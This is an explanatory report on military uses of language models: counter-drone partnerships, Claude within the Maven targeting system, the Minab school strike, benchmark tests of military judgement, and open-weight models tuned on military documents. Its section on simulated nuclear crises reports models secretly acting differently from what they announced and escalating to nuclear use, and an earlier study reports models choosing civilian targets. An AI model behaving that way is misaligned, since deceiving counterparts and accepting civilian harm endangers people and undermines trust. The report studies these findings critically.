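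Conventional software also helped in the simulation. Across four communication conditions, with Flash-Lite in every team, intruders got through in 32% of runs when one model commanded all four defenders, and in 15% when each defender had its own model and a fixed auction procedure decided who pursued whom. When Flash-Lite had more freedom to set the bids, the figure rose to 53%. GPT-6.1 Sol used the same freedom well, but its team still let intruders through no less often than Flash-Lite did when choosing from preset options.

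The experiment made the task easier for the language models than it would be in practice, because it paused the game while they answered and gave them clear reference photographs instead of distant views from a sensor.

Language models look more useful where an operator must interpret written information. For example, a model could compare an alert with the day's flight permissions, a guard's phone report and last week's incidents, and flag that a survey company has permission to fly along the fence until noon. It could also summarise a night's alerts for the next shift, or answer questions about which responses the rules allow near a public road.

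Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, tested something similar with four Brazilian Air Force image analysts. The analysts answered ten multiple-choice questions about radars and antennas with the official manual beside them. A retrieval system running on an offline laptop answered the same questions. Both got 8 out of 10 right, but the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average and the system took 7.1.

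Four people and ten questions are too few to show that the system is as accurate as an analyst. The laptop also took about 43 seconds per question, during which the drone in the example would fly 1.7 kilometres. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, but an operator would still do better to ask such questions before or after the alarm.

### What OpenAI and Anduril announced

Anduril announced a partnership with OpenAI on 4 December 2024 to improve how US and allied counter-drone systems detect, assess and respond to threats in real time. The companies would "explore" how advanced models could summarise urgent data, reduce the burden on operators and improve their understanding of the situation. Of these tasks, summarising suits a language model best. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* quotes an Anduril spokesperson as saying that adding OpenAI's tools to Lattice would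 help operators assess drone threats "more quickly and accurately". Neither company gave a figure for the improvement it expected.

According to the announcement, the models would be trained on Anduril's "industry-leading library of data on CUAS threats and operations". CUAS is the military abbreviation for counter-drone systems. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024), OpenAI would use the data to train its own software for these systems. Anduril did not list the library's contents, which could include radar tracks, pictures, radio recordings and operators' actions.

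The companies also did not say whether the data would be used to train a separate fine-tuned copy or the general models behind ChatGPT, or who would keep the resulting weights. A separate copy seems much more likely, since Anduril is unlikely to want to share its advantage with competitors that also buy OpenAI's models.

OpenAI and Anduril also did not disclose whether any money was involved, according to Albon of the trade publication C4ISRNET. Defense One suggested that the partnership might be connected to a $100 million Pentagon contract that Anduril had won the same week. The contract was to extend Lattice's data network to all the armed services and combatant commands over three years. Operators have a reason to want summaries when a network carries so many reports, but neither company confirmed the link.

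### The objections of OpenAI's staff

Some OpenAI employees objected on an internal forum the day the partnership became public. They asked for more transparency and doubted that OpenAI could confine its technology to defence against drones. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which draws on messages seen by The Washington Post, reports that one employee asked how the company would prevent the technology's use against crewed aircraft. Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI* reports that another said Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, also began as a defence against air attack.

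OpenAI's leadership replied that the work was defensive. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, described it as narrowly focused on protecting US personnel and facilities from unmanned aerial threats, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new defense contract completes its military pivot*. The work does differ from other weapons work, because a drone has nobody on board and shooting one down can save the people it was about to hit. A mistake by the system would most likely destroy someone's camera drone, although falling debris and stray shots can still injure people.

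But the employees had good reason to ask about crewed aircraft. Although Anduril described the project as counter-drone work, it included "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats that US and allied forces face. Radar, sensor fusion and threat assessment work much the same way for crewed aircraft as for drones. Whether OpenAI's technology is used only for its stated purpose therefore depends mainly on the contract, which the companies have not published.

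### What Anduril has built since

Anduril's counter-drone business has grown. In October 2025 it won an Army competition for fire control, the software that works out how to aim a weapon at a moving drone (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). The Army also chose Lattice to connect the counter-drone part of its air defence command system (Munoz, *US Army, Anduril reach deal on IBCS Maneuver programme*). Vincent reports that by September 2026 a military task force on drones had picked Lattice as a main command system under an $87 million contract.

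It is not known whether OpenAI's models have any part in this. In an account of the Arizona exercise, Vincent credits Lattice and mentions no language model. Two years after the announcement, neither company is publicly known to have fielded a counter-drone product from the partnership. The work may be secret, or it may never have gone beyond the exploration the companies first described.

The military is also looking to other companies for software to analyse drone sightings. In December 2026 AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm, was trying to move a counter-drone analytics prototype from Base Operations into regular use, according to Vincent (2026), in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*.

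### Voice commands for drone swarms

OpenAI's next reported drone project was less clearly defensive. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a six-month, $100 million contest to develop autonomous drone swarms that commanders can direct by voice. The organisers were the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and a new autonomous warfare group under US Special Operations Command, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

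Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites unnamed people who said OpenAI had partnered with two of the defence companies the Pentagon selected. Two of these people said OpenAI's technology would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to its weapons or have authority over targets. They were describing a plan, and OpenAI's actual contribution may have been different.

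A language model that only translates a commander's orders into instructions for drones can still affect what the drones do. Suppose a commander orders a swarm to search the road north of a bridge but stay away from the village, and the model leaves out the part about the village. The drones then receive a valid instruction that the commander never gave. The software could catch many such errors by displaying each instruction and waiting for the commander to confirm it, which would take a few seconds.

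Google also submitted a successful proposal but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on the use of Claude, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). If so, Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare did not extend to all work on autonomous drones.

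### Ukraine's shared battlefield data

Anduril's library is private, and outsiders can use it only on terms that Anduril accepts. Ukraine's government has instead given many developers access to its recordings through two platforms, the Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers AI Labs, while trying to keep the recordings under its control.

Brave1, the government's defence technology organisation, set up the Dataroom with the armed forces, the defence ministry, a military intelligence research institute and Palantir. The first aim was to detect and intercept aerial threats, including the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models*. In January, Gosselin-Malo's *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026) described it as a platform for Ukrainian defence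 companies. More than 100 of them had access by June, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. They could train and test models on ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, taken in different weather.

In March, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that Ukraine would open its battlefield data to allies who wanted to train drone software (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). Resilience Media describes this as a shift from giving single companies access to historical data to letting several companies train on data that Ukraine updates almost in real time. The updates matter because both sides keep changing their drones, and a detector trained on last year's drones may miss newer ones.

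Britain became the first foreign partner in Avengers AI Labs through an agreement signed in Kyiv on 24 August. The platform's data comes from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). In September, Ukraine opened the platform to British companies (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Up to 12 of them may train models there on 5 million frames of combat footage (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*).

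These images show attack and reconnaissance drones, tanks, artillery and infantry, so the platform supports attacks on people as well as defence against drones. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time, Antoniuk reports. The 70% figure is not enough to judge the systems' accuracy without a false-alarm rate, because a system can find more targets by flagging more objects.

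The main safeguard is that developers never receive the footage. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that developers submit their training code to a secure platform, which trains the model, and that they "cannot copy or extract the data itself". The platform follows guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and outside firms audit it every year. This is stricter than handing over a copy, which Ukraine could not take back or stop others from passing on.

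Control also gives Ukraine bargaining power. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that Kyiv is turning its data into strategic leverage. A partner that trains on Ukraine's platform depends on it every time, but would need Ukraine only for new recordings if it had its own copy of the existing ones.

In June 2026 the company Enabled Intelligence planned to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage from the war, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. If a company holds such recordings on its own servers, the controls on Ukraine's platforms don't protect them.

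It is also unclear who keeps the models. A company that builds interceptors has to install the trained weights in its drones, so the weights must eventually leave the platform. They may carry traces of individual images, even though the footage stays. Ukraine could inspect a model before releasing it, demand a copy or forbid the developer to sell it to certain countries. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026) reports that the public releases about the Dataroom do not specify data rights or commercial terms. OpenAI and Anduril have not publicly specified these terms either and, unlike Ukraine, have not explained how they guard the data.

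## Intelligence analysis and targeting: Claude in the Maven Smart System

When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven is Palantir's software for combining intelligence data and supporting targeting, and Claude was the language model inside it. Pentagon officials have openly discussed Maven's role in the war but have said very little about Claude's.

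### What Maven does and what a language model adds

Maven puts data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted communications and documents on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in pictures, draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select one, compare the time, distance and fuel involved in reaching it with different aircraft and missiles, order the strike and then watch the result.

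Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

Palantir connects language models to Maven through its AI Platform, which lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded and build assistants that draw on the military's own information. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses.

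Accounts differ on Claude's role in choosing targets. Klare writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the combined system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an optional interface that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets.

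Both accounts could be right. If an officer asks for the ten most important missile sites, Claude might pass the request to other software and write up the results. The targets would then come from the other software, but Claude's wording and ordering could still influence which one the officer looks at first.

### One target, from raw data to a decision

In the invented HERON report, six missile launchers arrived on Tuesday at a warehouse in the port of Tarsk. The stages from such a report to a strike follow an outline by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, which Defense One summarises. Claude's contributions in this example are plausible guesses, because the Pentagon has not published a list of the model's tasks.

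A commander first asks for options against the enemy's missile forces. A satellite photographed the port that morning, and a computer-vision model marked three long vehicles beside the warehouse. An analyst asks the language model what is known about the site. The software retrieves the HERON report, the list of detections and an intercepted call about a convoy, and the model writes a summary, which is its first output in the process. A good summary would point out that HERON counted six launchers and the satellite image shows three vehicles, instead of reporting six launchers "confirmed by imagery".

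The analyst then asks for a draft entry for the target database and a ranking of the 40 candidate sites in the region. The ranking can matter more than the summary, because staff short of time may never reach the sites near the bottom. The analyst also has to compare the warehouse and its neighbours with the no-strike list, which contains protected places such as schools and hospitals. If the building next door became a clinic last year but the database still describes it as a store, the model cannot correct the entry unless a document it receives mentions the clinic.

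A weapons specialist then matches the target with a munition. Maven can rank the available aircraft without a language model. A lawyer advises the commander on the likely consequences of the strike, perhaps after reading the model's summary. Planners add the target to the war plan, and the operations staff turn the plan into orders for particular units.

Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, and in this example they do. But the analyst, the lawyer and the commander may all have relied on the same summary. If the summary wrongly lists six launchers as confirmed by imagery, all three can approve the target without noticing the error.

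### Venezuela: reports from unnamed sources

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026. The public evidence that they used Claude in the operation comes from unnamed people. The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 February that they had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026).

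*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites two sources who said the military used Claude during the operation as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not establish what Claude did. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence, and may have done so here. The Journal and Axios may have spoken to some of the same people, in which case their reports are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

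What happened afterwards is also disputed. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had involved Claude. The official took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disapprove. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir beyond routine technical matters. Scientific American reports that Anthropic also disputes that its contact with Palantir was meant to signal disapproval.

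### Iran: what officials have confirmed

The evidence for Iran is stronger. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video briefing on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data in seconds. The next day, Stanley described how Maven takes a user from identifying a target to striking it. Klare quotes both men, but neither mentions Claude in the quoted remarks.

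The best official evidence that Maven used Claude came six months later. Vincent reports that when Emil Michael described the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic in September, he said all the Maven work had switched "months ago". Maven must therefore have used Anthropic's models before. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude only hours before the first strikes on Iran, and replacing it took months, so Claude was almost certainly still in Maven when the war began.

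The details of what Claude did there come from the press. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and gave precise coordinates. The Post cited three people familiar with the system, according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper that carried its story. The Post's account describes Maven with Claude as a component and does not show which of the targeting tasks Claude performed.

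The District Court found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. This contradicts a source cited in Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*, who said that the company could see how the military used Claude, even on classified systems, and was confident that all of it complied with company policy. The court's finding deserves more weight than an unnamed source's claim.

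### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. The school had once been part of a neighbouring military base but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. Central Command's preliminary assessment was that US intelligence maps did not show the change. According to Klare's account of the assessment, the site was also on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised. Even so, he describes AI's role as unclear, and officials told The New York Times in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

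Later reporting gave AI a larger role in the strike. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed old intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings in a partisan newsletter, but its headline overstates them, since AI was only one of several causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

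In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October.

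No public evidence shows that Claude had any part in selecting the school. Bloomberg's report about Maven does not settle the matter, because Maven generated targets from databases and computer vision before it included a language model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played. He added that the use had not broken the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, 2026). He had no way to check how carefully anyone had reviewed this target, so he could only have been judging the general arrangement.

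### Tests of models on military decisions

No error rates from the field have been published, so the closest evidence comes from academic tests in which models read an account of a conflict and recommend what to do. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Three military law experts wrote checklists for marking the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the laws of war at 92.0% of the points where a legal limit applied. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%, while three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31% and 39%.

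The models' military judgement suffered most when information was unreliable. Li and colleagues scored each plan from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. Claude averaged 0.84 with complete information and 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of it. When they replaced 40% of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, its score fell to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the others, so a summary of the Tarsk warehouse could omit the discrepancy between six launchers and three vehicles.

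These scores have weaknesses. The three language models that did the marking were also among the models tested. When using the checklists, they agreed with human experts on 85% to 93% of a sample of 27 scenarios. Developers have released stronger models since the tests in early 2026, and the version of Claude in Maven had different safeguards from the public one. The benchmark also did not test the kind of error reported in Minab, where the records may have been consistent but years out of date.

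In an older experiment, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 make a series of decisions in 90 simulated crises. All three models chose some civilian targets, and they accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall tested ordinary public models and does not claim that the results predict how versions adapted for the military behave.

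### How people respond to machine advice

Human review protects civilians only if reviewers notice when the machine is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

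In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably inflated. Their count of 516 cadet trials almost exactly matches the number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519), which suggests they may have counted all of those rounds. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching AI advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice.

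The cadets may have performed better because of their training, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the researchers tested the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The groups also differed in the practice rounds, where the civilians were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the cadets 77%.

Reviewing a target in Maven is also harder than the task in the experiment. The cadets could check the advice against a picture in front of them, but an officer looking at a roof from above may have no way to tell that the building is a school. The experiment also didn't test whether people miss a danger when the machine gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more such errors of trust when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better targeting system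 could therefore make its users less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

Distrust of automated systems can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result under extreme stress.

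### Models in simulated nuclear crises

In 2024 Rivera and co-authors found that several language models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

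Claude escalated to using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, with models reaching it only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two cases were accidents built into the game, whose rules sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation and the rules raised it to the maximum.

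GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline and in 17% of games without one. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

These results are weak evidence about Maven. The models were playing national leaders in a contest that somebody had to win, and nobody would die if they chose badly. An analyst who asks for a summary of reports about a warehouse gives a model much less freedom and a different aim. There is also no public evidence that the Pentagon lets a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The effect of deadlines is more relevant to ordinary use. It suggests that a model that seems cautious in a test without time pressure may behave differently when its instructions stress a deadline. The Pentagon would need to test its models with realistic instructions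 and time limits to find out.

### Speed, staff and checking

The first argument for Maven is speed. Cooper argues that commanders who can make sense of their data quickly can act before the enemy reacts. An army that finds a mobile launcher an hour sooner may destroy it before it fires. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, called the Iran campaign the first large combat operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by technology and AI, as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). His praise is weak evidence because Palantir sells the system, but the number of strikes supports the claim about speed.

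Maven also reduces the number of staff needed for targeting. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. But Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership only in November 2024, so little or none of this saving can be due to Claude. The only public figure for the effect of language models comes from an unnamed official, who told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. That figure measures only speed, so it doesn't show whether the targets were better chosen.

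A language model could also improve the checking by comparing every entry in a target database with recent reports, school directories and social media posts, and flagging any building whose use may have changed. Staff could not do this by hand for the more than 13,000 targets that the White House said US forces struck in the first 38 days. Asking models to reason about the law before answering may also help. In tests by Li and colleagues, a reasoning mode raised Claude's legal compliance from 92.0% to 94.5%. Some useful checks can be done without AI, such as using ordinary software to flag every entry that nobody has reviewed for five years.

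The main objection is that armies may use the extra speed to strike more targets instead of checking them better. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers shared the final review around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target. The number of reviewers is not public, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before the war. That makes the pace less alarming, but an old target file needs a fresh check before the strike. Defense One concludes from the Minab strike that Central Command was acquiring targets faster than it could verify them.

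Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, worries that human approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output. Kahn and colleagues point out that commanders may set procedures instructing staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such a procedure can approve a bad target without any personal error of judgement. The staff cuts in Bloomberg's account of Minab are a similar problem, because an army that saves analysts' time has to choose between using it for checking and employing fewer people.

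Joshi raises a different doubt, which better summaries and rankings would not resolve. Maven can make an army very efficient at destroying targets even if nobody has explained how destroying them will achieve the aims of the war.

Anthropic could not have provided the missing oversight from outside the Pentagon's networks, and the companies whose models have since replaced Claude in Maven would need access to those networks to provide it. If the Pentagon kept its records of what users asked Claude on 28 February and in the weeks before, its investigators can find out whether the model processed the entry for the school.

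## Open-weight models tuned on military documents

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an army or its contractor can carry out the last stage of training itself. The US Army, two American companies and a group of Chinese researchers have done this with manuals, doctrine or military conversations. The original model's developer may never learn about it.

### From a manual to a tuned model

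*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes in unusual detail how a US Army research centre developed TRACLM, three generations of small models. Ruiz and Sell downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified publications from the Army's website, which came to about 80 million word fragments. Training even a small model from scratch takes trillions of fragments, so they started from models that others had already trained.

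The researchers trained the first generation on the raw text, which teaches a model to continue a manual but not to answer questions about it. For the third, they cut the documents into passages and had a larger open model, Mixtral, write questions and answers about each one. Mixtral also graded its own output and made up to ten attempts per passage. This produced about 500,000 pairs, which the researchers mixed with 300,000 from a public dataset. Writing the pairs and training the model took about three days on university computers.

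TRACLM, a model tuned on Army text, scored 69.9% on 577 exam questions from West Point and the Army's staff college. A general chat model built from the same starting weights scored 60.8%, so the Army text probably helped. But Llama 3 8B, a newer model of similar size with no Army tuning, scored 72.9%. Its lead of about 17 questions could be chance, but even so, the better general model made up for its lack of Army training.

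Ruiz and Sell also asked TRACLM for the eight principles of sustainment, the Army's term for supply and support. It listed seven correctly but gave "awareness" where Army doctrine has "integration", though Ruiz and Sell credited it with "perfect recall". Zephyr, a general model, did far worse and later misidentified Class V supplies, which are ammunition, as repair parts. TRACLM's error is harder to notice because the rest of its list is correct.

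### EdgeRunner 20B against GPT-5

EdgeRunner AI sells models that run on a soldier's own device without a network connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million questions and answers drawn from military documents and websites. One model summarised each document, a second used the summary and a passage to write question-and-answer pairs, and a third accepted, corrected or rejected them.

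Tuning can also damage a model. The team did two training runs that were identical except that each adjustment to the weights was ten times larger in one. On a test of general military knowledge, the model trained with smaller adjustments made 13% more errors than the finished EdgeRunner 20B, and the model trained with larger ones made 128% more.

The team compared EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5, which was then one of OpenAI's best models, on four tests. They ran each test three times, with both models reasoning for a short, medium or long time before answering, which gave twelve comparisons.

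| Test | Questions | Who wrote them | EdgeRunner's errors relative to GPT-5's (medium setting) | EdgeRunner's result at low, medium and high settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | AI helped, officers checked | 27% fewer | tie, tie, win |
| Combat medic | 446 | AI helped, officers checked | 32% more | tie, tie, loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | A former Army cyber expert | 39% more | tie, tie, tie |
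| General military knowledge | 5,000 | AI helped, officers checked | 5% fewer | loss, win, win |

The company concludes that its model has reached parity with GPT-5 on military tasks, based on three wins, seven ties and two losses. But a tie means only that the difference could be due to chance, and ties are common in small tests. On a 142-question test, even 39% more errors counts as a tie. The clearest loss, which also matters most in practice, was on the combat medic questions, where EdgeRunner made about 69% more errors than GPT-5 at the high setting.

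The paper gives only relative error rates. Five per cent fewer errors could mean a score of 90.5% against 90%, or 52.5% against 50%, and a commander deciding whether to rely on the model would want to know which. The paper also leaves the untuned gpt-oss-20b out of its results on the military tests, so readers cannot tell how much of the performance came from the 1.6 million military records and how much from OpenAI's original training.

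A model small enough to run on a laptop came close to a much larger one on several kinds of military question. It also kept nearly all of its general ability. Of six public benchmarks, it showed a significant loss only on school mathematics, and only at the low setting.

### What tuning adds to retrieval

An army could instead use a model without further training and let it search the manuals. Neither paper compares this approach with tuning. In EdgeRunner's tests, both models answered without searching any documents, although the company's product can search a user's documents and link to the passages it used. One sample question includes the name of the manual it is about, so a search would probably have found the right page for GPT-5 too.

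Retrieval has advantages over tuning for facts. When the Army revises a procedure, replacing a file updates a retrieval system, but a tuned model may keep giving the old answer until it is retrained. Soldiers can also check an answer against the retrieved passage, and that check would have exposed TRACLM's wrong principle at once.

Tuning helps more with language. A model tuned on terms such as Class V can interpret a question, and the passage that answers it, without a glossary. It can also answer when the search finds nothing useful, and it can save time on weak hardware by doing without retrieved text. FitzGerald and colleagues found that a MacBook Air processes about 365 word fragments a second, so 2,000 fragments of retrieved text would delay an answer by more than five seconds.

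The company's own tests cannot settle the question. EdgeRunner adapted the software that wrote its training data to help write three of the four tests. The team used different instructions and removed close duplicates, but the reference answers may still resemble those the tuned model learned to give. Another language model marked each answer by comparing it with the reference, which could favour answers in a similar style. EdgeRunner keeps the questions secret for security reasons but offers audits to US military staff and civil servants. An auditor could run the untuned model, the tuned model and GPT-5 on the same questions, each with and without the manuals. Until someone does, retrieval seems safer for facts, with tuning as a supplement for jargon.

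### Defense Llama

Less public evidence is available about Defense Llama. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* describes the model as a version of Llama 3 tuned on material that included military doctrine and the laws of war. The company also trained it to write in the style of the US intelligence community. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reported after a live demonstration that officials were already trying it on several classified networks.

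The Intercept (2024) reported that N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, called a sample answer in Scale's advertising "generic to the point of uselessness to almost any user". Scale replied that the sample only illustrated that a customised model can answer military questions, and did not represent the deployed product. That is a fair defence of the advertisement, but no public test shows whether the deployed model is better than ordinary Llama 3.

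Scale AI's later product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, offers custom models built on Llama 3 for uses including target analysis. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised a contract with Scale from $100 million to $500 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). The contract, which covers sifting data and supporting decisions, is good evidence of demand for Scale's services but not of how well the tuned models work.

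### ChatBIT and the Chinese military's move to Chinese models

Meta allowed Scale to use Llama for defence work but gave no such permission to the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how they tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogue records they gathered online. Two of the institutes involved belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Profit.

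The researchers wanted to reduce invented answers, which they considered too common for intelligence work. They reported that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another tuned Llama model, on BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. An answer that gives a missile's range as 300 kilometres instead of 3,000 would score only slightly lower, so the results are weak evidence that ChatBIT invented less. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, judged that ChatBIT appeared successful in demonstrations. Nothing public shows that Chinese forces used it in operations.

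Chinese military buyers now request Chinese models by name. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents. In one, a unit wanted DeepSeek for translation and flight path analysis, and another called for a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. In May 2026 the military invited comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network with no internet connection. A July notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range with functions including "intelligent attack", according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

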